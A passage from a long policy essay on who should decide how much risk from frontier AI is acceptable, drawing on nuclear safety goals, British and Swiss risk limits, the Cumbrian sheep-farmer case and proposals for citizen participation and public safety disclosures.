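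The reply about speed is the hardest to answer. Khlaaf and West concede that settling tolerances can take "years or decades", whereas Astra was released four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. A developer that waited for democratic agreement would have had to operate without a limit or hold back its product in the meantime. This justifies company thresholds only as a stopgap, because a legislature can choose a general limit in advance and leave experts to apply it quickly to each model.

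Leaving the public out doesn't reliably save time either, because people who had no part in a decision can still fight it afterwards. *Risk and Democratic Process* describes how American efforts to set standards for toxic chemicals dragged on through lawsuits, political opposition and disputes about the analysis, and how local resistance stalled waste facilities.

### What tests of a model leave out

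An expert with a proper mandate can still measure the wrong thing. Safety frameworks mostly start with a model's ability and identify the harm it might cause. Critics would instead start with a harm and look for all the contributing factors, of which the model may be only one.

Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The best-known failure was that of the levees around New Orleans, and the city later got a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure also made the storm deadlier. An engineer who examined only the levees would have missed much of the reason people died, even if all of the engineer's findings were correct.

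Fake sexual images of real people show the same problem in AI. A developer can test whether its model produces such images, but whether a realistic image is abusive depends on whether the person in it consented, which nobody can tell from the image alone. Victims and the organisations that work with them know whether there was consent. A perfect test score would also do nothing about images that already exist. Preventing the harm also requires action by the people who assemble training data, the websites that host the images, the search engines that lead people to them and the payment companies that make them profitable.

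A safeguard that works in testing can also weaken in ordinary use. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's protections may become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of single questions wouldn't detect this, no matter how many it included.

Tests of models suit the skills of the people who run them. Large developers employ many machine-learning engineers, who can automate thousands of test questions and then retrain the model, but probably far fewer fraud investigators or psychiatric nurses. Public institutes have adopted many of the same methods. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they relied mainly on standard benchmarks. A danger that benchmarks don't measure can drop out of the public discussion, even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

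Mulligan and Bamberger see a related weakness in risk-based regulation, which can leave open the question of "risk to what values". They would strengthen the agencies that already know a field and have them share methods for assessing AI, instead of giving everything to a new AI regulator. People who understand medical devices would then judge an AI system that reads scans, and would presumably ask what happens when a tired radiologist stops double-checking it.

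The main argument for testing models is timing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. If a bank tests the model in its own systems six months later, that is too late to prevent misuse elsewhere. A safeguard the developer installs also covers every customer who uses its service, while thousands of small businesses would struggle to build their own. For some dangers, the setting hardly matters. Instructions for making a pandemic virus are dangerous whether they come from a tutoring app or a laboratory assistant.

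A wider view also makes it easier to avoid blame, because each contributor to a harm can point to the others. A single developer with one published score is easier to hold to account.

The objection about scope is strongest for fraud, sexual abuse and bad medical advice, where the harm depends on what many people do, and weakest for rare, irreversible disasters. The first group may be large. In a rough estimate of cyber harm by Anterola and colleagues, most of the added harm came from low-skill crime.

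Unlike the complaint about legitimacy, this one is about measurement, and it applies even when the experts have nothing to gain. AISI is independent of the companies, but its simulated network still had no active defenders. A company may also prefer a narrow definition of safety because it can meet that definition by itself. The remedy is to involve more kinds of experts, so the complaint doesn't reject expertise.

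### What the sheep farmers knew

Some critics go further and say that people without scientific training know things experts miss. Their best-known example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on their pastures, and the government banned the movement and slaughter of their sheep. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but restrictions on a few farms lasted until 2012.

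The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, caesium remained available to plants, so the sheep went on eating it. Scientists fenced some sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers, who knew about sheep but not the chemistry, warned that animals used to open hillsides would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons.

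The farmers also wanted to know whether some of the contamination had been there long before Chernobyl. Many suspected it had, because the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, was nearby. The scientists regarded the question as closed, and officials assured the farmers that they could distinguish Chernobyl fallout from older contamination. Later measurements attributed about half of the caesium to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

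The farmers' advice about the pens improved the answer to the scientists' question, while their suspicion of Sellafield raised a different question. The US National Research Council allowed for both kinds of contribution in *Understanding Risk* (1996), thirteen years after its report on separating assessment from management. It recommended involving affected people while analysts are still formulating the problem, and going back and forth between analysis and discussion. Early involvement lets people help choose the question, instead of only disputing the answer once the assessment is finished.

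Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, proposed "technologies of humility" in a 2003 essay of that title. These are methods for examining how experts have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how a society can learn from what happens. She contrasted them with "technologies of hubris", predictive techniques that provide less certainty and control than their users claim.

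A hospital's IT manager might well have framed the Astra question differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, but hospitals often have old scanners with publicly known flaws, which staff can't simply patch because the manufacturer has to approve the change. The manager would probably learn more from a test of how cheaply a model lets a criminal attack a thousand such hospitals at once. Both questions are technical and experts could answer either, but choosing between them depends on whose problem comes first.

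The Cumbrian case supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts on sheep who lacked certificates, rather than lay people. The farmers' experience gave them no special insight into nuclear physics. By the same reasoning, teachers, nurses and IT managers can correct AI developers about what happens in schools, wards and server rooms, but no comparable group of ordinary people has long experience of engineered viruses. Virologists are likely to remain the best source of facts about that danger, though they have no better claim than anyone else to say how much of the risk to accept.

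This objection also applies to measurement, and to public institutes as much as to companies. The scientists in Cumbria were too confident that their knowledge applied to the hills, even though they had nothing to sell.

### When the public gets risk wrong

Experts sometimes miss what farmers know, but the public also sometimes fears the wrong things. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who soon joined the US Supreme Court, argued this in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating the soil there. Even if they had been, they could have eaten small amounts on 70 days a year without significant harm. Spending another $9.3 million on cleanup would have raised this to 245 days.

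Breyer thought public alarm, the laws Congress passed in response, and regulators' cautious assumptions reinforced one another, so the country spent heavily on tiny risks and neglected larger ones. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, who would compare risks across agencies and direct money where it would save more lives.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people feel strongly about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is. They also judge a danger more likely if they can easily recall an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

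Public opinion about AI could easily go wrong in the same way. After a frightening hack, voters might demand restrictions that also block the tools hospitals use to defend themselves. They might also ignore a serious danger because it has never happened and is hard to picture. Anyone who wants the public to set the limits has to take this problem seriously and cannot answer it just by citing Cumbria.

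People who refuse to accept a risk haven't always misjudged its size. Shrader-Frechette, in *Risk and Rationality*, reports that only 10% to 12% of Americans would voluntarily live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste facility. Industry spokespeople attribute this to ignorance and paranoia. She argues that this charge misframes the dispute, as does the opposite charge that industry irresponsibly endangers people. Someone could fully accept the engineers' estimate and still resent bearing the risk of producing other people's electricity.

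Sunstein largely agrees that such values should count. He thinks governments should respond to what people care about but not to their factual errors. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to decide which disagreements are errors, and experts will be tempted to say that most of them are. The scientists in Cumbria, for example, would have been wrong to treat the farmers' suspicion of Sellafield as a misunderstanding.

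Breyer and Sunstein make a good case against letting passing public moods set a risk limit. Their arguments give much less support to an AI company that wants to set the limit alone. Breyer's experts were public servants with no product to launch, while a developer's staff face commercial pressures that can distort their judgment. Even if the public badly misjudges probabilities, that gives a company no better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

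### Too little analysis?

Critics of technocratic framing often distrust formal risk analysis. Mulligan and Bamberger cite legal scholar William Boyd's view that risk assessment developed to discipline government agencies rather than to reveal truths about the world. But defenders of risk analysis often claim less for it than these critics suggest. According to *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), they want it to be one major consideration in a decision, and no economist or policymaker has argued that it should be the only one. The example is a waxy, carcinogenic coating that keeps vegetables fresh for longer. An analyst can weigh the workers' cancer risk and the cost of labour and materials against the value of reducing food spoilage, but this does not settle whether it is fair to give workers cancer so that shops can sell more vegetables.

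AI developers have also faced the opposite criticism, that they do too little formal analysis. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The versions reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since replaced several of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay in a series that presents its authors' own views.

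Like Stelling and colleagues, they found no company that stated how much risk it would accept, and no process for estimating the total risk. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate their chances of failing to anticipate, detect, or guard against a dangerous ability, and the risk that remains after that. Each chance can look small by itself, but if a dangerous ability is coming and each of the three steps independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Readers can't notice this if a framework lists dangers and safeguards without any probabilities.

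The essay also inserts missing words into companies' statements to show where they left out their own uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models, and the essay adds "we believe". Meta described thresholds that "prompt particular measures", and the essay adds that this happens only if test results indicate that the model might have reached them. These small additions turn statements about a model back into statements about what a company thinks of it.

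The best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its policy because nobody understood the danger well enough, yet it promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. The two statements would have been consistent if Anthropic had estimated the risk from persuasion and found it low, but a poor understanding of the danger is not evidence that the risk is low.

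One objection is that any such number would be a guess, and Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a defensible estimate for biological attacks. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess is still useful if the developer says how uncertain it is and updates it. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. This reply is mostly convincing, but the danger described in the 1980 dissertation remains. If a company publishes an estimate of 1% with a range from 0.01% to 20%, many people will remember the 1% and treat it as a finding. They can still dispute that figure, though, which they couldn't do if the company had only called the risk "low".

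Collman and colleagues are less convincing about motives. They say companies avoid these estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and lawmakers. The incentive is real, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains the omission, and a lack of good data would explain it too. They also believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI and that nobody needs a formal assessment to see this, so a low estimate from a company would probably not change their minds.

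They disagree sharply about the danger itself with Khlaaf and West, who call existential risk speculative. But both groups of critics object that developers state no numerical limit that outsiders could hold them to. When experts do a formal analysis, they can hide value judgments in the method. A company that does no formal analysis can hide them even better, because there is no method to inspect.

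The lack of estimates is a measurement problem that public institutes share. AISI's results for Mythos Preview and Astra are success rates on tasks, which do not give a probability of catastrophe. Better estimates would not resolve the complaint about legitimacy. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk to society exceeds its expected benefits. A company could follow that rule and publish every number, and it would still have decided by itself how many lives the benefits were worth.

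## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable?

Decades before AI companies began setting their own thresholds, nuclear regulators had to decide how much risk a new technology could impose on the public. They set numerical limits, but it took a long time and they argued about nearly every number.

### How nuclear power got its limits

In 1954 Congress required nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", but left the regulator to define the term. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials then licensed reactors for years without stating how much risk they were accepting. They had no method for estimating it until 1975.

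In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed setting a limit by drawing a line on a graph of accident frequency against accident size, which he measured by the radioactive iodine released. Accidents above the line are unacceptable. Farmer's line allows an accident twice as large only if it happens about half as often or less. Anyone who draws such a line makes two value judgments. They choose its height by deciding how much harm people should accept, and its slope by deciding whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each.

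Chauncey Starr, the engineer who thought a technologist's job ended with quantifying risks, also proposed limits. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) suggested an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the routine risks of living, and a much lower target for designers. The paper's abstract gives the target as 10⁻⁸ and, in brackets, as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. These figures differ by a factor of ten, because 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. Khlaaf and West repeat the mismatched pair, as does the NRC history. Among a million people living near reactors, the first figure means one death in 100 years and the second means one in 10. Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which fits 10⁻⁸ if the natural risk is 1 in a million a year, or 10⁻⁷ (0.1 deaths per million) if it is 1 in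 100,000.

Starr, who by then worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, relied heavily on the self-interest of plant owners. A serious accident ruins an expensive plant, so he thought owners might often want a stricter standard than the public would. The regulator would mainly have to add features that protect only the public, such as containment buildings and remote sites. This argument doesn't transfer well to AI, because helping a stranger make a weapon doesn't damage the model. Starr's suggestion that people near a plant should receive compensating benefits doesn't transfer well either, since a cyberattack can hit people anywhere.

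Other proposals differed widely. For accidents expected once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, the reactor company General Atomics suggested a limit of either 100 eventual cancer deaths or 0.1. An industry association wanted plants to spend up to $100 to avoid one unit of radiation exposure, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. The NRC proposed $1,000, or $10 million per life by the same conversion.

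The most complete early proposal came from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety in 1980. The committee compared nuclear power with coal, estimating that coal pollution would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a bit more than a large plant produces in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths for the same output. It also gave extra weight to large accidents, using a coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent, an accident that killed 100 people at once would count as about 250 separate deaths (100^1.2).

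*Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) called setting safety goals for nuclear plants a "predominantly social and political task", unlike the technical task of estimating risks. Experts nevertheless wrote the first draft of the goals, and others responded to it. NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) lists two public workshops in 1981, public comments and four public meetings in 1982, and a two-year trial from 1983. Industry, public interest groups and universities took part in the workshops. The commissioners, who are appointed rather than elected, adopted the final goals in August 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident that prompted the work.

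Under the 1986 policy, nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The commissioners took "no significant risk" to mean that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant. They applied the same percentage to cancer deaths within 10 miles. If accidents of all kinds kill 50 in every 100,000 people a year, the limit for sudden deaths is 1 in 2 million a year.

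Several choices remained in dispute until the end. The NRC had first proposed averaging the cancer risk over 50 miles, which makes a plant look safer because the average includes many people who would receive little radiation. The advisory committee was divided on whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or just comparably safe, and it worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate decisions. The final policy dropped the dollar figure. It also counted only deaths, although a later staff paper, NRC (1998), cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can be a major consequence.

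Two other features limit what AI regulators can learn from the goals. First, the NRC didn't make them the sole basis for licensing plants, and noted that exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily be a significant risk. Second, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. AI safety frameworks are largely about deliberate misuse, the kind of risk the NRC left out.

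### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a hazard in a given year, while societal risk concerns single events that kill many people. A limit on one does not limit the other. For example, the NRC's advisory committee pointed out that the cancer goal is an individual limit, even though the NRC had applied it to "the population", because it doesn't depend on how many people live near the plant. If cancer kills 2 in every 1,000 people a year, the goal allows 2 extra deaths per million people a year. That means one death every 500 years for a plant with 1,000 neighbours and two deaths a year for a plant with a million.

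*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a principle that goes back to a 1974 law. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. That evidence is only partly relevant, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people living near a plant may have no choice about the risk and get no benefit from it.

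Britain also sets limits on how often the transport of dangerous substances may cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. It treats once in 10,000 years as unacceptable and once in a million years as acceptable.

If AI created a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people in Britain, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. Each of Britain's 68 million people would face an annual risk of death of about 1.5 in a million from such an attack.

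| Type of limit | British limit | AI attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.5 in a million | 68 times below the limit |
| Individual, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1.5 in a million | slightly above the limit |
| Societal, unacceptable, for 1,000 deaths | once in 10,000 years | 10,000 deaths once in 100 years | 100 times too frequent |
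| Societal, unacceptable, extended to 10,000 deaths | once in 100,000 years | 10,000 deaths once in 100 years | 1,000 times too frequent |

The danger is nearly negligible under the individual limits, but under the societal limits it is far beyond anything Britain accepts from a chemical tanker. The last row extends the British limit in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, as on Farmer's curve. The attack would be over the limit without that extension, since it already breaks the limit for an event a tenth as deadly. Giving large accidents slightly more weight wouldn't explain the gap between the individual and societal results. With the advisory committee's exponent, 10,000 deaths count as about 63,000, which raises the individual figure only to about 9 in a million.

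The two verdicts differ because regulators designed the individual limits for hazards that threaten a limited number of people nearby. A risk of 1 in a million a year means, on average, one death every 100 years among 10,000 people, but 68 deaths a year across Britain and about 8,000 a year across the world. A limit of "1 in a million" copied from nuclear power to AI is therefore much laxer than it appears. A limit on mass-casualty events makes more sense for the disasters that AI companies test for. An individual limit is still useful for protecting small groups that face unusually high risks, such as patients at hospitals that criminals attack repeatedly.

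Khlaaf and West report Starr's view that autocracies and armies rely too much on a societal scale of risk, while democracies use a mix of both scales. They see the current push for military AI as a shift towards the autocratic approach. This criticism may be fair for a government that weighs only total losses, but it isn't a good reason to avoid societal limits in the modern sense, which usually make regulators stricter about large disasters.

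Countries also disagree about how strict to be. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable even if it is expected only once in a billion years. These limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British transport limit. Technical reasons can hardly explain all of a difference that large, though tunnels and tankers may deserve different treatment.

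### Using a risk limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk thresholds before anyone can estimate AI risks reliably. Somebody first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. Analysts then map how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm. They use the map to work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold. Developers would still make most decisions by testing capabilities, but they would have a reason for where they set the capability threshold.

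Risk limits would fill a gap in current frameworks. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies seem to consider mostly whether a capability could cause a large disaster, not how likely that is, so their thresholds can be too strict or too lax. Risk limits would also let people compare different dangers. If a company's biology threshold allows one expected death a year and its cyber threshold allows 100, the company could probably save lives by moving safety effort from biology to cyber.

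They discuss four objections:

- *Nobody can estimate the risks well.* They agree, and for this reason want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them.
- *AI has countless uses, and developers can't answer for all of them.* They reply that regulators can specify which harms count, for instance large single events for which no other company could be held responsible.
- *A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.* They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack without calculating the total.
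- *People won't agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be.* They reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

The reply to the last objection is convincing, but the reply to the one about low estimates is only partly convincing. If five assessors each estimate the probability of a different step in a biological attack, and each halves their estimate, multiplying the five gives an overall probability 32 times too low. Splitting the work makes it harder for one person to aim for a convenient answer, but does little about a bias that all the assessors share. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to consider who produces the estimates.

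A company would also find it hard to divide up a limit alone, because it can't calculate its share without knowing how much other developers get. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about their sum. If a country accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from all advanced AI, and divided it equally among five developers with four dangers each, every developer would get 1 in 200,000 for each danger.

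Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to set a risk limit: comparing with risks people already accept, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry. Maritime regulators went further than most by calculating how much benefit should justify one death, but they took the ratio from aviation and measured aviation's benefits by company revenue. The same method would undervalue AI's benefits if a cheap medical discovery saved many lives but earned little money.

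Some people would call AI safe enough if it does no worse than the average human worker. Khlaaf and West reject this standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is strongest when many hospitals or banks use the same model, because every copy can make the same mistake on the same day, while human workers tend to make different ones.

This history also complicates Khlaaf and West's claim that broad democratic deliberation largely produced America's safety limits. The NRC consulted widely, but regulators elsewhere often borrowed numbers with little sign of public debate. Established industries show that public bodies can set limits and answer for them, but they are weaker evidence that the public chose those limits.

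### Is AI too new for numbers?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that methods for modelling nuclear risk transfer directly to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and combine the probability of each step, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to spot. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no agreement on the best method for modelling AI risk.

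People made a similar point at a session that Britain's AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants stressed how little data exists on past AI incidents, but others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. The dates support this objection. Farmer proposed his curve eight years before the first large study of reactor risk, and in 1973 American officials suggested a numerical limit for serious accidents.

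A society can decide how much risk it would accept before it can tell whether a technology meets that standard. For example, it could say that an AI-assisted attack killing 10,000 people should happen less than once in 100,000 years, even if the best current estimate ranges from once in 50 years to once in a million years. The limit would show that the evidence is inadequate, and by how much, though it wouldn't settle whether to release a model. However, participants at the AISI session warned that numbers can make it harder to see how far thresholds depend on value judgments.

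### Red lines and intolerable risks

Some proposals would prohibit certain things instead of setting an acceptable probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any level. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, the signatories asked governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026.

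A red line avoids arguments about probabilities only if it bans something people can choose not to do. A government can stop making landmines or refuse to let AI systems launch nuclear weapons. But a developer can't guarantee that a useful model will never contribute to a biological attack. Under the cut-off formula, treating that harm as infinitely bad means restricting every model with any chance of causing it, which would probably rule out a good search engine too. A ban on models that give "significant help" with biological weapons would still require someone to decide how much help is significant.

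*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, is an attempt at something between a prohibition and a numerical limit. It recommends wide safety margins, comparison with suitable baselines, and limits chosen by people from several sectors. Its thresholds are meant to be "good, not perfect" and to favour safety when evidence is limited. It deliberately omits a standard severity scale and definitive probabilities, so a regulator would still have to make much of the hardest choice.

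"Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence" covers far more than most companies do, in eight areas that include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption as well as weapons and hacking. This breadth creates a problem, because its definition of intolerable risk includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people disagree about which changes are unwelcome. A religious conservative and a secular liberal could agree that a pandemic is intolerable but have opposite views on how chatbots should change family life. Legislatures are probably better placed to settle such questions, and they may have good reasons to leave some of them alone.

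The project also shows how consultation can change which harms are considered. The first draft covered only malicious uses of a model's abilities. Raman and colleagues added wider social harms after a roundtable, a workshop and written comments, and they say the workshop in particular influenced the revision. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government. Different participants might have produced a different list of harms, which is a reason to choose them carefully.

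*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. It compares AI with food and medicine, where manufacturers can't be the sole judges of their own products, and calls for independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as test against them. It doesn't count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the associations' funding. The comparison supports the case for independent judgment, but medicine regulators usually assess one product for stated uses, while an AI regulator would have to judge a model that people use for almost everything.

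European rules have so far left companies a lot of discretion. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from December 2024, called for developers to state the conditions under which development or release "will not proceed", including when they couldn't keep risk below an "unacceptable level". The final code also leaves companies to define their own criteria for accepting risk. Jackson and colleagues note that the code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. This is still better than a purely private standard, because companies have to commit to criteria that a regulator can question. But two companies could both follow the code while accepting very different levels of risk.

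### Asking the public

It is hard to find a survey or citizens' assembly that has asked a representative group how large a chance of an AI disaster they would accept in return for stated benefits. The survey at the Harvard talk on AI extinction instead asked how likely people thought a disaster was, and someone who answers 1% may consider that risk either tolerable or outrageous. Participants in public "red-teaming" events, such as one at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, tried to make chatbots misbehave. They could reveal faults, but nobody asked them how much risk was acceptable. The OECD has held a public consultation on thresholds, but people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the population.

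A useful question would have to specify the harm, its probability, the period, the benefits and who gets them. For example, a survey could ask: "Would you accept a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, if the same systems prevented 1,000 deaths a year from disease?" The expected loss from attacks is 0.1 deaths a year, so a person who only counts expected deaths would say yes. Someone who refuses might care more about mass killings, distrust the promised benefit, or have misread the number. Organisers would need follow-up questions to tell these reasons apart.

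They would also have to describe the same risk in more than one way. The British example can be described as a 1.5 in a million chance of death for each person or as a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. If most people accepted the first description and rejected the second, an organiser who used only one would determine the result by choosing it. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it over several days, can deal with this better than a short survey because its members can see both descriptions and explain which matters more to them.

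Steingrüber and Baum (2025) warn in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that participation can be "democratic in name only". They are discussing who should choose the values built into AI systems, but the warning applies to risk limits too. They judge a procedure by how it turns people's views into a decision. Voting, random selection and deliberation can be democratic if done properly, but deciding by bowling tournament can't be, no matter who enters. If a company invited 100 citizens to discuss AI risk, chose the questions itself and then picked which advice to follow, it would have consulted the citizens but kept the decision for itself.

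Steingrüber and Baum also examine the argument that large groups make better decisions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Voters also aren't independent if they have all read the same alarming headline. The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer, and the question of how much risk is acceptable may not have one. If it does, a majority of experts might find it more reliably than a majority of the public.

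The better argument for public participation is that people shouldn't have to bear a serious risk that others impose without giving them a say. Steingrüber and Baum aren't sure this argument works for AI values, partly because it's unclear whether a chatbot's values coerce its users. The argument seems stronger for catastrophic risk. People who dislike a chatbot's opinions can often switch to another one, but they can't opt out of a pandemic. And because everyone shares the risk, we can't give each person the level they prefer.

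### Which body should decide?

Companies know their models best, and a limit set by a company is better than none. But companies profit from releasing their models, and no company can decide how much of a national risk limit its rivals should get. Companies also lack some relevant facts. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold intelligence about possible attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences.

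Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Regulators can compare companies and revise a limit when the evidence changes. But they are not automatically independent of industry. In its 1986 policy, the NRC gave the danger of "instability and unpredictability for the industry" as one reason for preventing severe accidents. Industry and the public had the same interest in that case, but when their interests conflict, a regulator that wants an industry to succeed may be tempted to accept too much risk.

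Legislatures have a better claim than regulators to decide how to trade lives against benefits, because voters can replace legislators. But legislatures often avoid the decision. Congress left "adequate protection" undefined, and California's law on advanced AI defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not what yearly probability of one is too high. Their reluctance to set a number is understandable, since an opponent could campaign against a politician who voted to accept 100 expected deaths a year. When legislatures don't choose, someone else has to, and that person will usually be less accountable.

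Members of a citizens' panel aren't running for office or selling a product, and they have time to understand a trade-off that voters would normally meet as a slogan. But nobody elected them, a small group can be unrepresentative by chance, and the organisers have a lot of influence over what it hears. These weaknesses are good reasons to limit a panel to advising a legislature, but they don't justify ignoring it. To make the advice harder to ignore, the legislature could promise in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation.

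The most defensible arrangement is probably for a legislature to hear from a citizens' panel and then set an overall limit on the risk of large disasters. A regulator would divide that limit among dangers and developers, translate each share into capability thresholds, and check the companies' estimates. Companies would test their models and make the case that they comply. Steingrüber and Baum also suspect that neither experts nor the public will be sufficient alone, and lean towards combining expert judgment with public participation. The weak point is that the legislature may refuse to name a limit. The regulator could then propose one and invite objections, as the NRC did.

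Speed is less of a problem than the NRC's seven years suggest. During its two-year trial, the NRC kept its provisional goals out of licensing and checked what they would have changed in several earlier decisions. An AI regulator could do the same within months by applying a provisional limit to models that companies have already released. If the limit would have blocked nearly all or none of them, people could debate whether the limit, the risk estimates or the decisions to release the models were wrong.

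No national body can represent everyone at risk, though. The NRC could identify who lived within 1 and 10 miles of a reactor, but an AI model that people can use across the world has no such boundary. A limit that Californians or Europeans choose also exposes people in Kenya and Peru to risk, though they have no vote in either place and may get a smaller share of the benefits. An international agreement could give them a voice, but governments would have to agree on a limit, and Britain and Switzerland haven't agreed on one for tankers and tunnels.

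## What should a public safety statement disclose?

No matter who sets the limit on AI risk, most people will learn whether a model meets it from a statement they didn't help write. To judge the statement for themselves, they must be able to distinguish what the testers measured, what the testers inferred from those measurements, and what someone decided.

The measurement is the easiest part to disclose. A reader needs the task, the number of attempts, the budget, whether the model's safeguards were active, and the result with its margin of error. It also helps to know what kind of evidence supports each claim, because a system card can state claims with equal confidence even when the evidence behind them differs. Samadi (2026), an individual researcher, explains in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that a benchmark score supports a claim about one task, while a successful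 attempt to break a safeguard proves that a weakness exists but not how common it is. A report that a safety board reviewed a release shows that the review took place, but not that it was good.

The verdict also depends on a threshold, so the statement should say who set it and whether they did so before seeing the result. It should say which mistake its authors most wanted to avoid. If they mainly feared delaying a useful product, a hospital that mainly fears attacks will know that it needs stronger evidence than they did. The statement should also say what evidence would have changed the verdict. If a company would have released its model as readily after six successes in ten attempts as after none, the test did not influence its decision, even if the test was excellent.

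A safety statement can easily leave out dissent. In the dioxin study, the seven pathologists called four votes a consensus, which hid the fact that three of them disagreed. A company can report how many reviewers objected, and why, without naming them. It should also say who gains from the release and whether outside testers such as METR depend on the company for access.

### Four proposed formats

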